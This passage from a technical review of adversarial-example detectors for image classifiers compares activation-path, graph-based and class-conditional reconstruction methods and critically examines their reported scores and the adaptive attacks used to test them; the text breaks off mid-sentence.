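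The most direct recent use of an evidential network in a detector is *AEGIS* (Boughdiri, Msahli and Bifet, 2026). It creates ten altered views of each image, for instance by flipping, blurring or compressing it, and measures how much the classifier's outputs and features change. An evidential network then turns five such measurements into a verdict and an uncertainty estimate. On a reduced version of ImageNet, the AUROC was 0.96 for FGSM, 0.94 for PGD and 0.88 to 0.91 for attacks that add a patch, change an object's appearance or distort the geometry. Processing ten views cancels the compute saved by using a single pass, and much of the signal comes from instability under small changes, while the evidential network makes the final decision. The training procedure is also puzzling, because Boughdiri and colleagues describe the evidential network as trained on benign images alone, yet it sorts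 images into six categories, five of which are types of attack.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) confirms the problem with relying on evidence alone. Standard attacks can make an evidential classifier choose the wrong class while its entropy stays below the rejection threshold, so the system accepts the error. The paper proposes including adversarial images in training and training the network to assign them high uncertainty.

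## The case for tracing which neurons an image activates

Another family of detectors checks which neurons produced a network's output, and needs only one version of the network, whereas Bayesian detectors compare several plausible versions. Each neuron computes a number, its activation, from the activations of the layer before it, and for any one image a small share of the neurons accounts for most of the final score. Supporters argue that a network uses much the same neurons to classify images of the same class, but different ones when it assigns an adversarial image to that class. If it classifies an altered truck as a cat, the neurons responsible should differ from those it uses for real cats. A detector can store the usual neurons for each class and flag any image for which the network uses too many others.

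In *Ptolemy*, Gan, Qiu and colleagues (2020) compare a neural network to a computer program, which runs only some blocks of its code for each input. They define an input's activation path as the neurons that contribute most to the network's output for that input.

Some mismatch seems likely because the perturbation is small. The first layers respond to the altered truck almost as they did to the original, while the last layer responds as it would to a cat, so the activity must change from one pattern to the other somewhere in between. But early layers mostly respond to edges and textures that many classes share, so the early activity from a truck image may not be unusual for a cat image. An attacker who can choose among many altered images may also find one that makes the change through neurons that real cat images activate.

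### Gates, effective paths and response maps

One early detector of this kind came out of research on explaining what networks do. In 2018, Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths*, attached an adjustable gate to every channel of a trained classifier. A channel is a group of neurons that respond to the same pattern at different positions in the image. Its gate multiplies the channel's output by a number $\lambda_k \ge 0$, so a gate at zero switches the channel off. For each image, they searched for the set of gates $\Lambda$ that minimises

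$$L\big(f(x),\, f(x;\Lambda)\big) + \gamma \sum_k |\lambda_k|,$$

where $f(x)$ is the original output and $f(x;\Lambda)$ is the output with the gates in place. The first term keeps the two outputs close, and the second closes every gate that the output does not need. The channels that stay open form the image's critical data routing path.

In VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier, about 14% of the channels were enough to preserve the predicted class. Switching off the most important 1% of these (0.13% of all channels) cut accuracy by at least a third, so the method finds channels that matter.

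The search preserves the predicted class even when that class is wrong, so it also works on adversarial images. In one example, an attack made the network classify a tabby cat as a car wheel. The gates for the altered image differed more from those for the original in higher layers, where they resembled the gates for real car wheels. When the target was "tiger cat" instead, the difference was hard to see because the two kinds of cat share most of their path.

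A classifier trained on the gates of benign and adversarial images reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.92. Wang, Su and colleagues tested it only on targeted attacks, with target classes assigned at random. They left out untargeted attacks because most of them lead to a class similar to the original, where the paths are hard to tell apart. This is a large omission, since an attacker who will accept any error will usually cause the image to be misclassified as a similar class.

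In 2019, Yuxian Qiu and colleagues replaced the gates with effective paths, which keep the neurons and connections that contribute positively to the output. The method computes these paths from the activations and weights, without a separate search for each image. It can also merge the paths of many images into one path for their class. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues write in *Anomaly Detection Based on Critical Paths for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) that the gates do not merge well, because the same channel can matter a lot for one image and little for another.

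Amirian, Schwenker and Stadelmann (2022), in *Trace and Detect Adversarial Attacks on CNNs using Feature Response Maps*, instead trace the activations of the last convolutional layer back to the pixels, which produces a map of the image regions that caused them. The map tended to concentrate on a small region for benign images and to spread out for adversarial ones. The detector divides the map into patches of 3 by 3 pixels, computes the entropy of each patch and compares the average with a threshold. The work was presented at a workshop in 2018 and posted online in 2022, so it belongs with the early detectors.

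On ImageNet with VGG19, the detector caught between 92% and 95% of the images from each of five attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. All five attacks were made without knowledge of the detector. A benign image can also produce an odd map. In one unaltered photograph of a submarine, the network responded mainly to an object in the background.

### How Ptolemy builds and compares paths

Ptolemy is a full detector built on effective paths, with a compiler and a chip design to make it fast.

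1. Classify the image and start from the last-layer neuron for the predicted class.
2. Find the neurons in the previous layer that contribute most to it, and keep the fewest that together supply at least a share $\theta$ of its value.
3. Do the same for each neuron kept, layer by layer, back to the first.
4. Record the path as a bitmask $P(x)$, a row of bits with a 1 for each neuron kept and a 0 for every other neuron.
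5. Compare this bitmask with the stored class path of the predicted class, and pass the similarity to a random forest, a collection of 100 decision trees that vote on whether the image is adversarial.

In step 2, the value of a neuron is a sum of products $w_j a_j$, where $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ in the previous layer and $w_j$ is the weight of the connection. Ptolemy ranks the products and takes the smallest set $J$ for which

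$$\sum_{j \in J} w_j a_j \;\ge\; \theta \sum_{j} w_j a_j .$$

If the products are 6, 3, 2 and −1, the total is 10. With $\theta = 0.5$ the path needs only the first neuron, and with $\theta = 0.9$ it includes the first two. The path never includes the neuron with the negative product. Zhao and colleagues object to this exclusion in effective paths because an attack can also change the class by suppressing the correct class, which a record of positive contributions to the wrong class may miss.

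Ptolemy builds the class path in advance from the training images of class $c$ that the network classifies correctly. It combines their bitmasks with a bitwise OR, so a neuron belongs to the class path $P_c$ if even one of those images used it. The similarity is then

$$S(x) = \frac{\|P(x) \,\&\, P_c\|_1}{\|P(x)\|_1},$$

where & keeps the bits that are 1 in both masks and $\|\cdot\|_1$ counts the ones. In words, $S$ is the share of the image's important neurons that at least one training image of the predicted class also used.

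Suppose a network has six neurons in one layer and four in the next.

| Image | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| Training cat A | 110000 | 1000 |
| Training cat B | 100100 | 1100 |
| Training cat C | 010100 | 1000 |
| Class path for "cat" | 110100 | 1100 |
| New benign cat | 110001 | 1000 |
| Truck altered to look like a cat to the network | 001011 | 1000 |

The new cat uses four neurons, three of which lie on the class path, so $S = 3/4$. The altered truck also uses four, but only the one in the second layer lies on the class path, so $S = 1/4$. A threshold of one half would separate them.

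The formula divides by the size of the image's own path because the class path merges the paths of many images and is much larger than any single one. As a result, $S$ takes no account of class-path neurons that are missing from the image's path. An image scores 1 if all its important neurons lie on the class path, even if no real cat image ever produced that combination.

The OR could also make the class path useless, because every image would score 1 if the path grew to include every neuron. Gan and colleagues found that the class path levels off after about 100 images. A single image's path is also sparse, generally containing less than 5% of the network's neurons even at $\theta = 0.9$.

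Ptolemy builds its class paths from benign images alone, but its random forest learns from labelled examples and so needs adversarial images for training. Ptolemy may therefore depend on the attacks that produced those images.

### Detection scores and running costs

The method works only if different classes have different paths. In AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier from 2012, the paths of ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes were 36.2% similar on average, and no pair among all 1,000 classes exceeded 44%. In ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the average was 61.2%. Gan and colleagues attribute this to the small number of classes and their resemblance to one another, as with cats and dogs.

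The greater overlap did not noticeably hurt detection. Against Carlini-Wagner images, Ptolemy had an AUROC of 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.95 on ImageNet. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that distinct class paths do not fully explain the detector's success.

The share $\theta$ matters more. On AlexNet, the AUROC averaged over five oblivious attacks was 0.86 at $\theta = 0.1$, 0.94 at 0.5 and 0.91 at 0.9. A low $\theta$ misses neurons that matter, while a high one adds so many that the class paths start to overlap. At the same three values, latency, the time from input to answer, was 4.7, 12.3 and 25.7 times that of classification alone.

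To reduce this overhead, Gan and colleagues designed three variants. The first replaces the ranking in step 2 with a fixed threshold, counting a neuron as important if its contribution exceeds it. The second also uses a fixed threshold but works forwards, picking out each layer's strongly active neurons while the chip computes the next layer. The third uses the fixed threshold in the first half of the network and the ranking in the second half. The table gives the latency of each as a multiple of the latency of classification alone.

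| Selection of neurons | AlexNet | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| Backward, by share $\theta$ | 12.3 | 195.4 |
| Hybrid | 1.7 | 47.3 |
| Backward, fixed threshold | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Forward, fixed threshold | 1.02 | 2.1 |

The abstract reports accuracy similar to or higher than that of earlier detectors, with an overhead as low as 2%. Gan and colleagues got the 2% figure for the forward variant on AlexNet, using a simulation of the special hardware. On the deeper ResNet18, the same variant doubles the latency, and the most accurate variant takes 195 times as long as classification. A software-only version of the basic method took 15 times as long on AlexNet and 51 times as long on ResNet50.

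Faster detection can also reduce accuracy. On AlexNet, the forward variant scored 0.03 below effective paths, while the backward variants scored up to 0.02 above them. The forward variant departs from the original idea because it selects neurons by how active they are, whether or not they contribute to the predicted class.

When the basic method stopped after the last three of AlexNet's eight layers, the AUROC was virtually the same and the latency was only 1.1 times that of classification. This doesn't fit well with the idea that an adversarial image starts on one class's path and ends on another's, since most of the useful difference seems to be in the last layers. Stopping early also matters for security, because an attacker then has only three layers to control.

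### An attack that copies activations

Gan and colleagues did test an attacker with full knowledge of the detector, which many designers of such detectors have not done. The attacker wants an image with the same path as a benign image of another class. Ranking and thresholds have no usable gradient, so they replaced this goal with a stricter one and made the attack copy the activations themselves. The attacker picks a benign image $x_t$ from the target class and minimises

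$$\sum_i \big\| z_i(x+\delta) - z_i(x_t) \big\|_2^2 ,$$

where $z_i$ is the list of all activations in layer $i$. The attacker repeats this for five images from different classes and keeps the result with the smallest sum. The attack has no perturbation budget.

Detection became less accurate as the attack copied more layers. An attack that copied three of AlexNet's layers was easier to detect than the standard attacks, while one that copied all eight was harder. Gan and colleagues conclude that Ptolemy can still defend effectively against it. They also found that choosing a target class with a path similar to the original's did not help the attacker much, which partly addresses the concern about tabby cats and tiger cats.

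The attack always changed the predicted class, and the mean squared change to the pixel values averaged 0.007 across images. If those values run from 0 to 1, this is a typical change of $\sqrt{0.007} \approx 0.084$ per value, or about 21/255. Attackers are commonly limited to 8/255 per value, so this test seems to have allowed larger changes than usual.

But the lack of a budget also shows that the attack fell short, because it could have brought the sum above to zero by making $x + \delta = x_t$. The altered image would then be a benign picture of the target class, and the detector would treat it like any other. Gan and colleagues accept that detection would fall to zero once the change was large enough to turn the picture into one of the other class. For the images that Ptolemy caught, the search had therefore stopped somewhere between the two pictures, with activations that still did not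 match the target's, so the result partly measures how well the search worked.

Copying every activation is also much harder than what the attacker needs to do. Gan and colleagues describe it as sufficient but not necessary for copying a path. The attacker doesn't need to copy a path either, because the detector compares the image with the merged class path. In the small example above, the class path has five neurons, and an image scores 1 if its path is any of their $2^5 - 1 = 31$ non-empty subsets. An attacker who copies every activation aims for one of these subsets and also tries to match the exact strength of every neuron in the network, including those that never enter a path.

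An attack closer to the detector's own rule would penalise only the neurons that lower the score. For the variants with a fixed threshold $\varphi$, the attacker could minimise

$$L(\theta_f, x', t) + c \sum_{j \notin P_t} \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_j(x') - \varphi}{T}\right),$$

where $\theta_f$ stands for the classifier's parameters, $t$ is the target class, $P_t$ is its class path and $r_j$ is the quantity that the detector compares with the threshold for neuron $j$. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as $r_j$ passes $\varphi$, and $T$ sets how steeply. This gives the search a gradient to follow and leaves it free to use the neurons on the class path in any combination.

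Gan and colleagues say they tried several heuristics and found copying all activations the most effective. They also tried a limited exhaustive search for images with exactly the right path, but it changed the pictures beyond recognition. They left more intelligent searches to future work. Their test is therefore weak evidence that Ptolemy would withstand a determined attacker, especially since a purpose-built attack later defeated Dense-Layer Analysis, another detector based on activations.

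### Which neurons respond, or how strongly

A bitmask records whether a neuron is important but not how strongly it responds. Zhao and colleagues found that effective paths can therefore fail completely on some inputs. They tested the method on fooling images, which are meaningless patterns evolved until a network assigns them to a class with high confidence. Across five networks, the AUROC was between 0.42 and 0.54, close to or below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. At a false positive rate of 5%, the detector caught under 9% of the patterns on every network and under 0.1% on two.

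They say this happens because the method selects neurons by working backwards from the predicted class, so an input that produces that class with high confidence tends to have a normal path. Fooling images are not adversarial in the usual sense, because they are not altered photographs. But an attacker who alters a photograph can also raise the network's confidence in a wrong class, for instance with a large $\kappa$ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. Gan and colleagues tested Ptolemy on Carlini-Wagner images whose top two classes had nearly equal confidence, so a good score on those images does not show that Ptolemy can detect high-confidence ones.

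Zhao and colleagues drew neurons at random from the effective paths and gave an anomaly detector their activation values instead of a bitmask. The AUROC on fooling images rose to at least 0.996 on all five networks. The effective paths had therefore already included the right neurons, but the bitmask had discarded the activation strengths that distinguished fooling images.

The same change had mixed effects on detecting adversarial images. It raised the AUROC on FGSM images from 0.73 to 0.998 for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but lowered it on Carlini-Wagner images from 0.89 to 0.80 for a ResNet on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

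Their own detector keeps the activation values and uses far fewer neurons. A critical detection path contains one neuron or channel per layer, so an image passing through a five-layer network yields five numbers. The detector finds a path for each class by trial and error.

1. Pick one neuron at random from each layer.
2. Record the activations of these neurons for the training images of the class, and fit a boundary around them.
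3. Score a mixed set of benign and anomalous images. Set the threshold so that 95% of the benign ones pass, and count how many anomalous ones the path catches.
4. Replace the neuron in one random layer and repeat steps 2 and 3. Keep the new path if it catches more.
5. Stop after 5,000 such changes, and run the whole search again until there are 21 paths for each class.

The boundary in step 2 is a sphere with centre $a$ and radius $R$, chosen to minimise

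$$R^2 + \frac{1}{n\nu}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v_i - a\|^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i,\;\; \xi_i \ge 0,$$

where $v_i$ is the list of activations for training image $i$, $n$ is the number of images, $\xi_i$ is the amount by which an image may lie outside, and $\nu$ sets the penalty for it. A new image that falls far outside the sphere for its predicted class looks anomalous, and the 21 paths vote on the final verdict.

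When the mixed set contained images from all five test attacks, the AUROC ranged from 0.91 to almost 1.00 across MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. When it contained only FGSM images, the results on other attacks were usually worse, and the lowest AUROC fell to 0.79, so the search depends on which attacks the designer knows about. Zhao and colleagues also took the benign images for the mixed set and for setting the final thresholds from the test data. Because the search made 5,000 attempts per path, some of the measured performance may come from fitting those images.

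The evaluation did not include an adaptive attack. The small number of neurons is a concern because an attacker who knows the target class's 21 paths would need to keep at most a few hundred of the network's many thousands of activations within their usual range. The voting rule is not smooth, but an attacker could use the gradient of the distance from each sphere's centre.

### From paths to graphs

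More recent detectors record the connections between neurons as well as the neurons themselves, and use a second network to learn which patterns are unusual. *NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) turns each classification into an inference provenance graph. Its nodes are the neurons or channels whose activation exceeds a threshold, each with a few statistics such as its average activation. An edge joins two nodes if one feeds into the other, and has a value derived from the classifier's weights. A graph neural network, which repeatedly combines each node's features with those of its neighbours, then classifies each graph as benign or adversarial.

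With a ResNet-20 classifier on CIFAR-10, the detector had an AUROC of at least 0.994 on each of six attacks when it was trained on that same attack. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 89% to 99% of the adversarial images. It also perfectly separated benign from altered inputs for two malware classifiers, each tested with one attack.

Ben Hmida and Khan consider their strongest result to be the detector's accuracy on attacks it was not trained on. A detector trained on three white-box attacks classified images from three black-box attacks with 98% accuracy, and one trained on the black-box attacks classified images from the white-box attacks with 97% to 100% accuracy. They conclude that different attacks disturb the flow of information through a network in similar ways.

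Two features of the experiment weaken that conclusion. The reported detection rates in the transfer test are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests about 30 adversarial images per attack. With so few images, a detector that misses several per cent of attacks could still get a perfect score. The attacks also had an $L_\infty$ budget of up to 0.3 (about 77/255), nearly ten times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. Changes that large disturb activations whether or not they are adversarial, so the detector may have learned to recognise strong noise. Testing it on random noise of the same size would help show whether it did.

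Ben Hmida and Khan say they did not test attacks designed to evade the detector, and they call such tests a crucial next step. The method's speed is also unclear, because they estimate that extracting a graph from the CIFAR-10 classifier takes 15 to 25 milliseconds, but their measurements show 16 to 21 seconds. They recommend the method for offline auditing and investigations, which fits the slower figure.

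All these detectors have to be rebuilt when the owner replaces the classifier, since neuron 500 in one network does not correspond to neuron 500 in another. *GraphRectify*, from October 2026, addresses this problem with a detector that summarises the activations at four stages of the classifier as four lists of 128 numbers and passes them to a graph neural network, which learns how they relate. This summary is much less detailed than a path, because it averages over the neurons in each channel and does not record which neurons mattered for the output.

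To move the detector to a new classifier, the method freezes the graph network and learns a translation for the new activations. It runs the same image through the old classifier too, and uses the old activations to correct the new ones:

$$\tilde v_i = v_i^{\text{new}} + \eta \tanh\!\big(R_i(v_i^{\text{new}}, v_i^{\text{old}})\big).$$

Here $v_i$ is the list of numbers for stage $i$, $R_i$ is a small trained network, and $\eta = 0.1$ limits how much any number can change. The old classifier must therefore keep running alongside the new one.

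Without this adaptation, the transferred detector had an AUROC of 0.30, well below chance. The adapted detector averaged 0.877 over three datasets and three pairs of networks, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new classifier. When only 1% of the data was available, the detector trained from scratch did better, with 0.789 compared with 0.764 for the adapted one.

These scores come from attacks that target the classifier and the detector together, with a budget of 8/255, which makes them more informative than NeuroTrace's. The attacker maximises

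$$L_{\text{classifier}}(x') - L_{\text{detector}}(x'),$$

where the second loss is small when the detector considers the image benign. But the attacks behaved strangely. One-step FGSM lowered the AUROC to 0.836, 20-step PGD to 0.874, and an attack with 100 steps only to 0.912. More steps should make an attack stronger, as Mądry and colleagues found for classifiers.

The fixed, equal weighting of the two losses is a likely cause. The classifier's loss can grow without limit, while the detector's loss cannot fall below zero. Once an image has fooled the classifier, a longer search can keep raising the objective by making the classifier more confidently wrong, even if this makes the image easier to detect. FGSM may also look better than it is, because some of its images probably fail to fool the classifier and so resemble benign ones. An attacker who adjusted the weights for each image, or stopped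 raising the classifier's loss once the image was misclassified, would probably do better than any of the four attacks. Even against these attacks, the detector was right only 71% of the time at its fixed threshold.

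## The case for reconstructing the image from its predicted class

Reconstruction detectors compare the predicted class with the picture itself, whereas activation-path detectors compare it with what happens inside the network. A reconstruction detector tries to rebuild the picture as a member of the predicted class. If an attacker has altered a handwritten 6 so that the network classifies it as a 7, the rebuilt picture should look like a 7. The altered picture still looks like a 6, so it differs a great deal from the rebuilt one, and the detector flags it.

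Designers of earlier reconstruction-based detectors didn't use the predicted class. They trained a model to rebuild benign images of every kind and assumed that it would fail on adversarial ones. But an altered 6 still looks like an ordinary 6, so a model that can rebuild any digit may rebuild it well. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) proposed rebuilding the image from its predicted class, which removes the need for that assumption.

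Probabilities make the difference clearer. The probability of an image $x$ is a sum over the classes $c$:

$$p(x) = \sum_c p(c)\, p(x \mid c).$$

If an attacker alters a 6 so that the network predicts 7, the image may still be quite likely among 6s but almost impossible among 7s. Its high $p(x \mid 6)$ keeps $p(x)$ high, so a detector that relies on $p(x)$ misses it, while one that relies on $p(x \mid 7)$ flags it. Class-conditional detection therefore only needs adversarial images to be abnormal for the class that the network predicts. This is a weaker assumption than that of Bayesian detection, which needs them to lie outside the training distribution altogether.

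However, reconstruction error is only a rough substitute for $p(x \mid c)$. It works if using the wrong class adds more error than the model already makes on benign images. This condition is easier to meet when the classes are a 6 and a 7 than when they are a shirt and a T-shirt, and easier for digits on a black background than for photographs.

### Rebuilding digits from capsules

Frosst and colleagues used capsule networks, which Sabour, Frosst and Hinton introduced in 2017. A capsule is a group of neurons that outputs a list of numbers. The list shows whether a feature or object is present and gives its pose parameters, which describe how it appears, such as a digit's slant or thickness. The last layer has one capsule for each class.

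Qin and colleagues developed the method further in 2019. The detector works as follows.

1. Train the capsule network to classify images, and train a second network to rebuild each image from the pose parameters. This reconstruction network has two hidden layers, with 512 and 1,024 neurons.
2. For a new image, find the predicted class and set the pose parameters of all the other classes to zero.
3. Feed the result to the reconstruction network, which outputs a picture.
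4. Measure the distance between this picture and the input, and flag the input if the distance exceeds the 95th percentile for benign validation images.

If $v_{C(x)}$ stands for the pose parameters of the predicted class and $r$ for the reconstruction network, the score is

$$d(x) = \big\| x - r(v_{C(x)}) \big\|_2 .$$

The method needs no adversarial images for training, and it adds little computation because the network already produces the pose parameters when it classifies the image.

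An ordinary network has no capsules, but groups of neurons in its last hidden layer can serve the same purpose. Qin and colleagues divided this layer into one group per class and used the sum of each group as the score for that class. The reconstruction network receives only the group for the predicted class. For comparison, they also built an unconditional version in which it receives the whole layer.

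On MNIST, the untargeted Carlini-Wagner attack changed the predicted class of every image in all three networks. The undetected rate was 19% for the capsule network, 28% for the conditional ordinary network and 63% for the unconditional one. With targeted attacks, the rates were 2%, 8% and 47%. Using the class therefore reduced the undetected rate by a large amount, and using capsules reduced it a little more.

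Against PGD, all three networks had an undetected rate of zero, so the class made no difference. The size of the perturbation probably explains this. Qin and colleagues allowed each of the 784 pixel values to change by up to 0.3, which can add up to an $L_2$ distance of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. The reconstruction network cannot reproduce such a pattern, so the perturbation alone raises the score. The Carlini-Wagner attack uses the smallest change that works, so most of the error comes from the wrong class.

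Frosst and colleagues compared the pictures that each class capsule produced for the same input. For benign digits, usually only the correct capsule produced a sensible picture. For FGSM images, none did, including the capsule for the true class, so a 6 misclassified as a 7 was not simply rebuilt as a 7. The attack had apparently scrambled the pose parameters as well as changing the class. This helps the detector, but an attacker has no particular reason to scramble them and can try to avoid it.

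Qin and colleagues also tested the detector on Corrupted MNIST, an existing collection of digits with 17 kinds of distortion, such as fog, blur or inverted colours, none of which targets the network. The capsule network misclassified up to 92% of the images, depending on the distortion, but the share that it both misclassified and failed to flag never exceeded 4.1%. The conditional ordinary network did about as well except when the contrast changed, where that share was 32.6%. These figures do not show how many correctly classified images the detector flagged.

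### An attacker who also lowers the reconstruction error

The score has a gradient, so an attacker can lower it directly. Qin and colleagues built a Reconstructive Attack that alternates between two goals. Each round first moves the perturbation $\delta$ towards a wrong class, as PGD does, and then towards a better reconstruction:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta + \alpha\beta \operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big),$$

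$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi\big(\delta - \alpha(1-\beta)\operatorname{sign}\nabla_\delta\, d(x+\delta)\big).$$

$\Pi$ is the projection and $\alpha$ the step size, as in PGD, while $\beta$ sets the balance between the goals. Qin and colleagues chose the $\beta$ that gave the strongest attack for each network and dataset. The table shows the undetected rates for untargeted attacks, in per cent. The first two attacks are oblivious. The budget was 0.1 for SVHN and for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing.

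| Images | Network | Carlini-Wagner | PGD | Reconstructive PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Capsule | 19 | 0 | 37.9 |
| MNIST | Ordinary, conditional | 28 | 0 | 87.7 |
| MNIST | Ordinary, unconditional | 63 | 0 | 70.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Capsule | 68 | 51 | 75.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary, conditional | 72 | 24 | 86.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Ordinary, unconditional | 87 | 34 | 90.0 |
| SVHN | Capsule | 94 | 68 | 97.5 |
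| SVHN | Ordinary, conditional | 90 | 89 | 99.5 |
| SVHN | Ordinary, unconditional | 95 | 92 | 99.9 |

Only the capsule network on MNIST kept the undetected rate below 50%. For the ordinary network on MNIST, using the class raised the undetected rate from 70.5% to 87.7%. When the attack was targeted, using the class lowered the rate slightly, from 71.2% to 68.1%. So the class information that exposed most oblivious attacks gave little or no protection against an attacker who took it into account.

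Qin and colleagues emphasise that their attack changes the predicted class much less often than a standard one. This is true for capsules on MNIST, where the success rate of targeted attacks fell from 86% to 50.7%, but it hardly applies elsewhere. The rate rose from 95% to 98.6% for the conditional ordinary network on MNIST and fell only from 84% to 82% for capsules on SVHN.

Attackers who lacked the network's parameters and made their images on a retrained copy did worse. On MNIST, their untargeted Reconstructive Attack had an undetected rate of 2.4% against the capsule network and 24.9% against the conditional ordinary network.

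Their main reply is that many of the images that evade detection are no longer adversarial. When they attacked photographs of house numbers with 0 as the target class, many of the images that got past the capsule network now looked like a 0 to a person as well, so a detector is arguably right to accept them. The attack's success also depended strongly on how similar the original and target classes looked for the capsule network, but not for the ordinary networks.

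This is a fair point about how to count, and an attacker who must make a 6 resemble a 7 loses much of the advantage of an invisible change. But Qin and colleagues support it with random samples of images, without measuring how many people would misread. They also used a budget of 25/255, about three times the usual limit for colour images, which leaves more room for visible changes. The reply also does not easily explain the 94% undetected rate for the Carlini-Wagner attack on SVHN, because that attack seeks the smallest sufficient change and ignores the reconstruction.

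### Why photographs are harder to rebuild

Frosst and colleagues had already warned that the method might not extend to CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, where two pictures with similar content can be far apart in $L_2$ distance. Qin and colleagues add that a photograph contains more than the object that determines its class. Pose parameters for "dog" may not encode the sofa behind the dog, so rebuilding the whole picture from them makes little sense.

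Suppose the reconstruction of a benign CIFAR-10 image is off by 0.1 for each of its 3,072 values. The $L_2$ distance between the image and its reconstruction is then $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 5.54$. A perturbation with an $L_2$ size of 0.5, unrelated to that error, raises the distance only to $\sqrt{5.54^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 5.57$. The score therefore barely changes unless the wrong class makes the reconstruction much worse.

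Qin and colleagues tested a capsule network with a deeper reconstruction network on CIFAR-10, using a perturbation budget of 8/255. At the same false positive rate, the version that reconstructed images from only the predicted class had a lower undetected rate than the one that used all the capsules. This shows that using the predicted class still helps on photographs, but not that the detector is good enough to use.

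Giving the model more information about the picture can improve the reconstruction. Kalaria, Hazra and Chakrabarti (2021), in *Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise*, used a conditional variational autoencoder. Each class has its own encoder weights, which compress the image to 128 numbers, and its own decoder weights, which expand them back into an image. If a classifier labels a picture of a cat as a dog, the picture goes through the encoder and decoder trained only on dogs and comes out distorted.

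Instead of a distance threshold, the detector uses a $p$-value. It counts how many of $N$ benign training images have a reconstruction error at least as large as that of the new image:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : d_i \ge d(x)\,\}}{N+1}.$$

If 99 of 9,999 training images have an equal or larger error, $p = 100/10{,}000 = 0.01$. Flagging every image with $p$ below 0.05 amounts to using the 95th percentile as the threshold.

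Against oblivious attacks, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 0.91 for FGSM, 0.86 for Carlini-Wagner, 0.78 for PGD and only 0.63 for an $L_2$ version of FGSM. For random noise it was 0.52 on MNIST and 0.51 on CIFAR-10, so the detector treated noisy pictures almost like clean ones, an advantage over detectors that react to any fine disturbance. Noise of this size rarely changes the predicted class, so the picture still goes through the right encoder and decoder.

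Kalaria and colleagues also reported the lowest sum of false positives, missed attacks and ordinary classification errors that any threshold could achieve. For PGD, it was 0.16 on MNIST and 0.59 on CIFAR-10. They present these sums as upper bounds on the system's risk, but they calculated them from oblivious attacks, so a stronger attack could push the risk higher.

Their own adaptive attack uses a gradient that combines the classifier's loss, weighted by $1-\sigma$, and the reconstruction error, weighted by $\sigma$. A higher $\sigma$ made the images harder to detect but changed the predicted class less often, and they conclude that fooling both models takes a visibly larger change to the image. They ran only targeted attacks, because the choice of autoencoder depends on the predicted class, which has no gradient. An attacker who will accept any wrong class can get around this by running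 a targeted attack for each of the nine and keeping the best result.

### When the discriminator does the work

Wang and colleagues first described their detector in 2021 and revised it in 2022. It uses a class-conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $c$ into an image $G(z \mid c)$. The discriminator receives a real or generated image $x$ and outputs the probability $D(x)$ that it is real and a probability $p_D(c \mid x)$ for each class. Training uses only benign images.

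The detector can then compute three quantities for an image whose predicted class is $\hat c$:

$$S_R = D(x), \qquad S_C = p_D(\hat c \mid x), \qquad S_g = \min_z \big\|x - G(z \mid \hat c)\big\|^2 .$$

An adversarial image should have a low $S_R$ because it does not look quite real, a low $S_C$ because it does not look like the predicted class, and a high reconstruction error $S_g$. To find $S_g$, the detector searches for the random numbers that bring the generated image closest to the input. On MNIST, this search takes about 300 steps of gradient descent. The discriminator-based detector computes $\log S_R + \log S_C$ and flags images with a low sum.

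Wang and colleagues measured the area under the ROC curve only up to a false positive rate of 0.2, so the maximum is 0.2. Random guessing gives a triangle of area $0.2^2/2 = 0.02$. The table gives this area for Carlini-Wagner images with high confidence in the wrong class and for FGSM images.

| Basis of the detector | MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
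| Reconstruction error | 0.153 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Discriminator | 0.192 | 0.188 | 0.182 |
| All three quantities | 0.192 | 0.180 | 0.162 |
| Older GAN detector that ignores the class | 0.098 | 0.058 | 0.057 |

On CIFAR-10, reconstruction did no better than guessing, and adding it to the discriminator's outputs made the detector worse. Wang and colleagues found that the generator could not reconstruct even benign photographs. MNIST digits of one class vary little, so the generator can usually produce a close match, but pictures of dogs differ in breed, pose, lighting and background. If a benign picture of a dog gets a large reconstruction error, a picture of a cat classified as a dog may not get a larger one. The search also took 12.9 seconds per CIFAR-10 image, compared with 0.002 seconds for the discriminator.

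They expected a better generator to help. When they replaced the generator with a network that starts from the input image instead of random numbers, the mean squared error on CIFAR-10 fell to about a tenth of its previous value. The classifier then gave the correct class for about 85% of the rebuilt adversarial images, up from 21%. They used this network only to correct the classifier's answers, not to detect attacks. A model that receives the whole image may rebuild an adversarial image as faithfully as a benign one, and the reconstruction error would then not distinguish them. A detector based on this error has to discard enough detail to reveal a wrong class while keeping enough to rebuild a benign image.

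The discriminator was more successful, and outperformed detectors based on Mahalanobis distance and kernel density on CIFAR-10. It still scored 0.150 to 0.159 on a 200-class subset of ImageNet. But this success is little evidence for reconstruction, because $S_C$ is a second classifier's assessment of the first one's answer. When the class predicted by the attacked network was excluded, the discriminator gave the correct class for 83% to 84% of the attacks that the detector caught on CIFAR-10. The detector may therefore work largely because images made to fool one network often failed to fool the other. Reporting $S_R$ and $S_C$ separately, or comparing them with an ordinary second classifier, would help to settle this, but Wang and colleagues did neither.

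An attacker who knows about the discriminator can try to fool both networks. For the adaptive test, Wang and colleagues print the attacker's objective as

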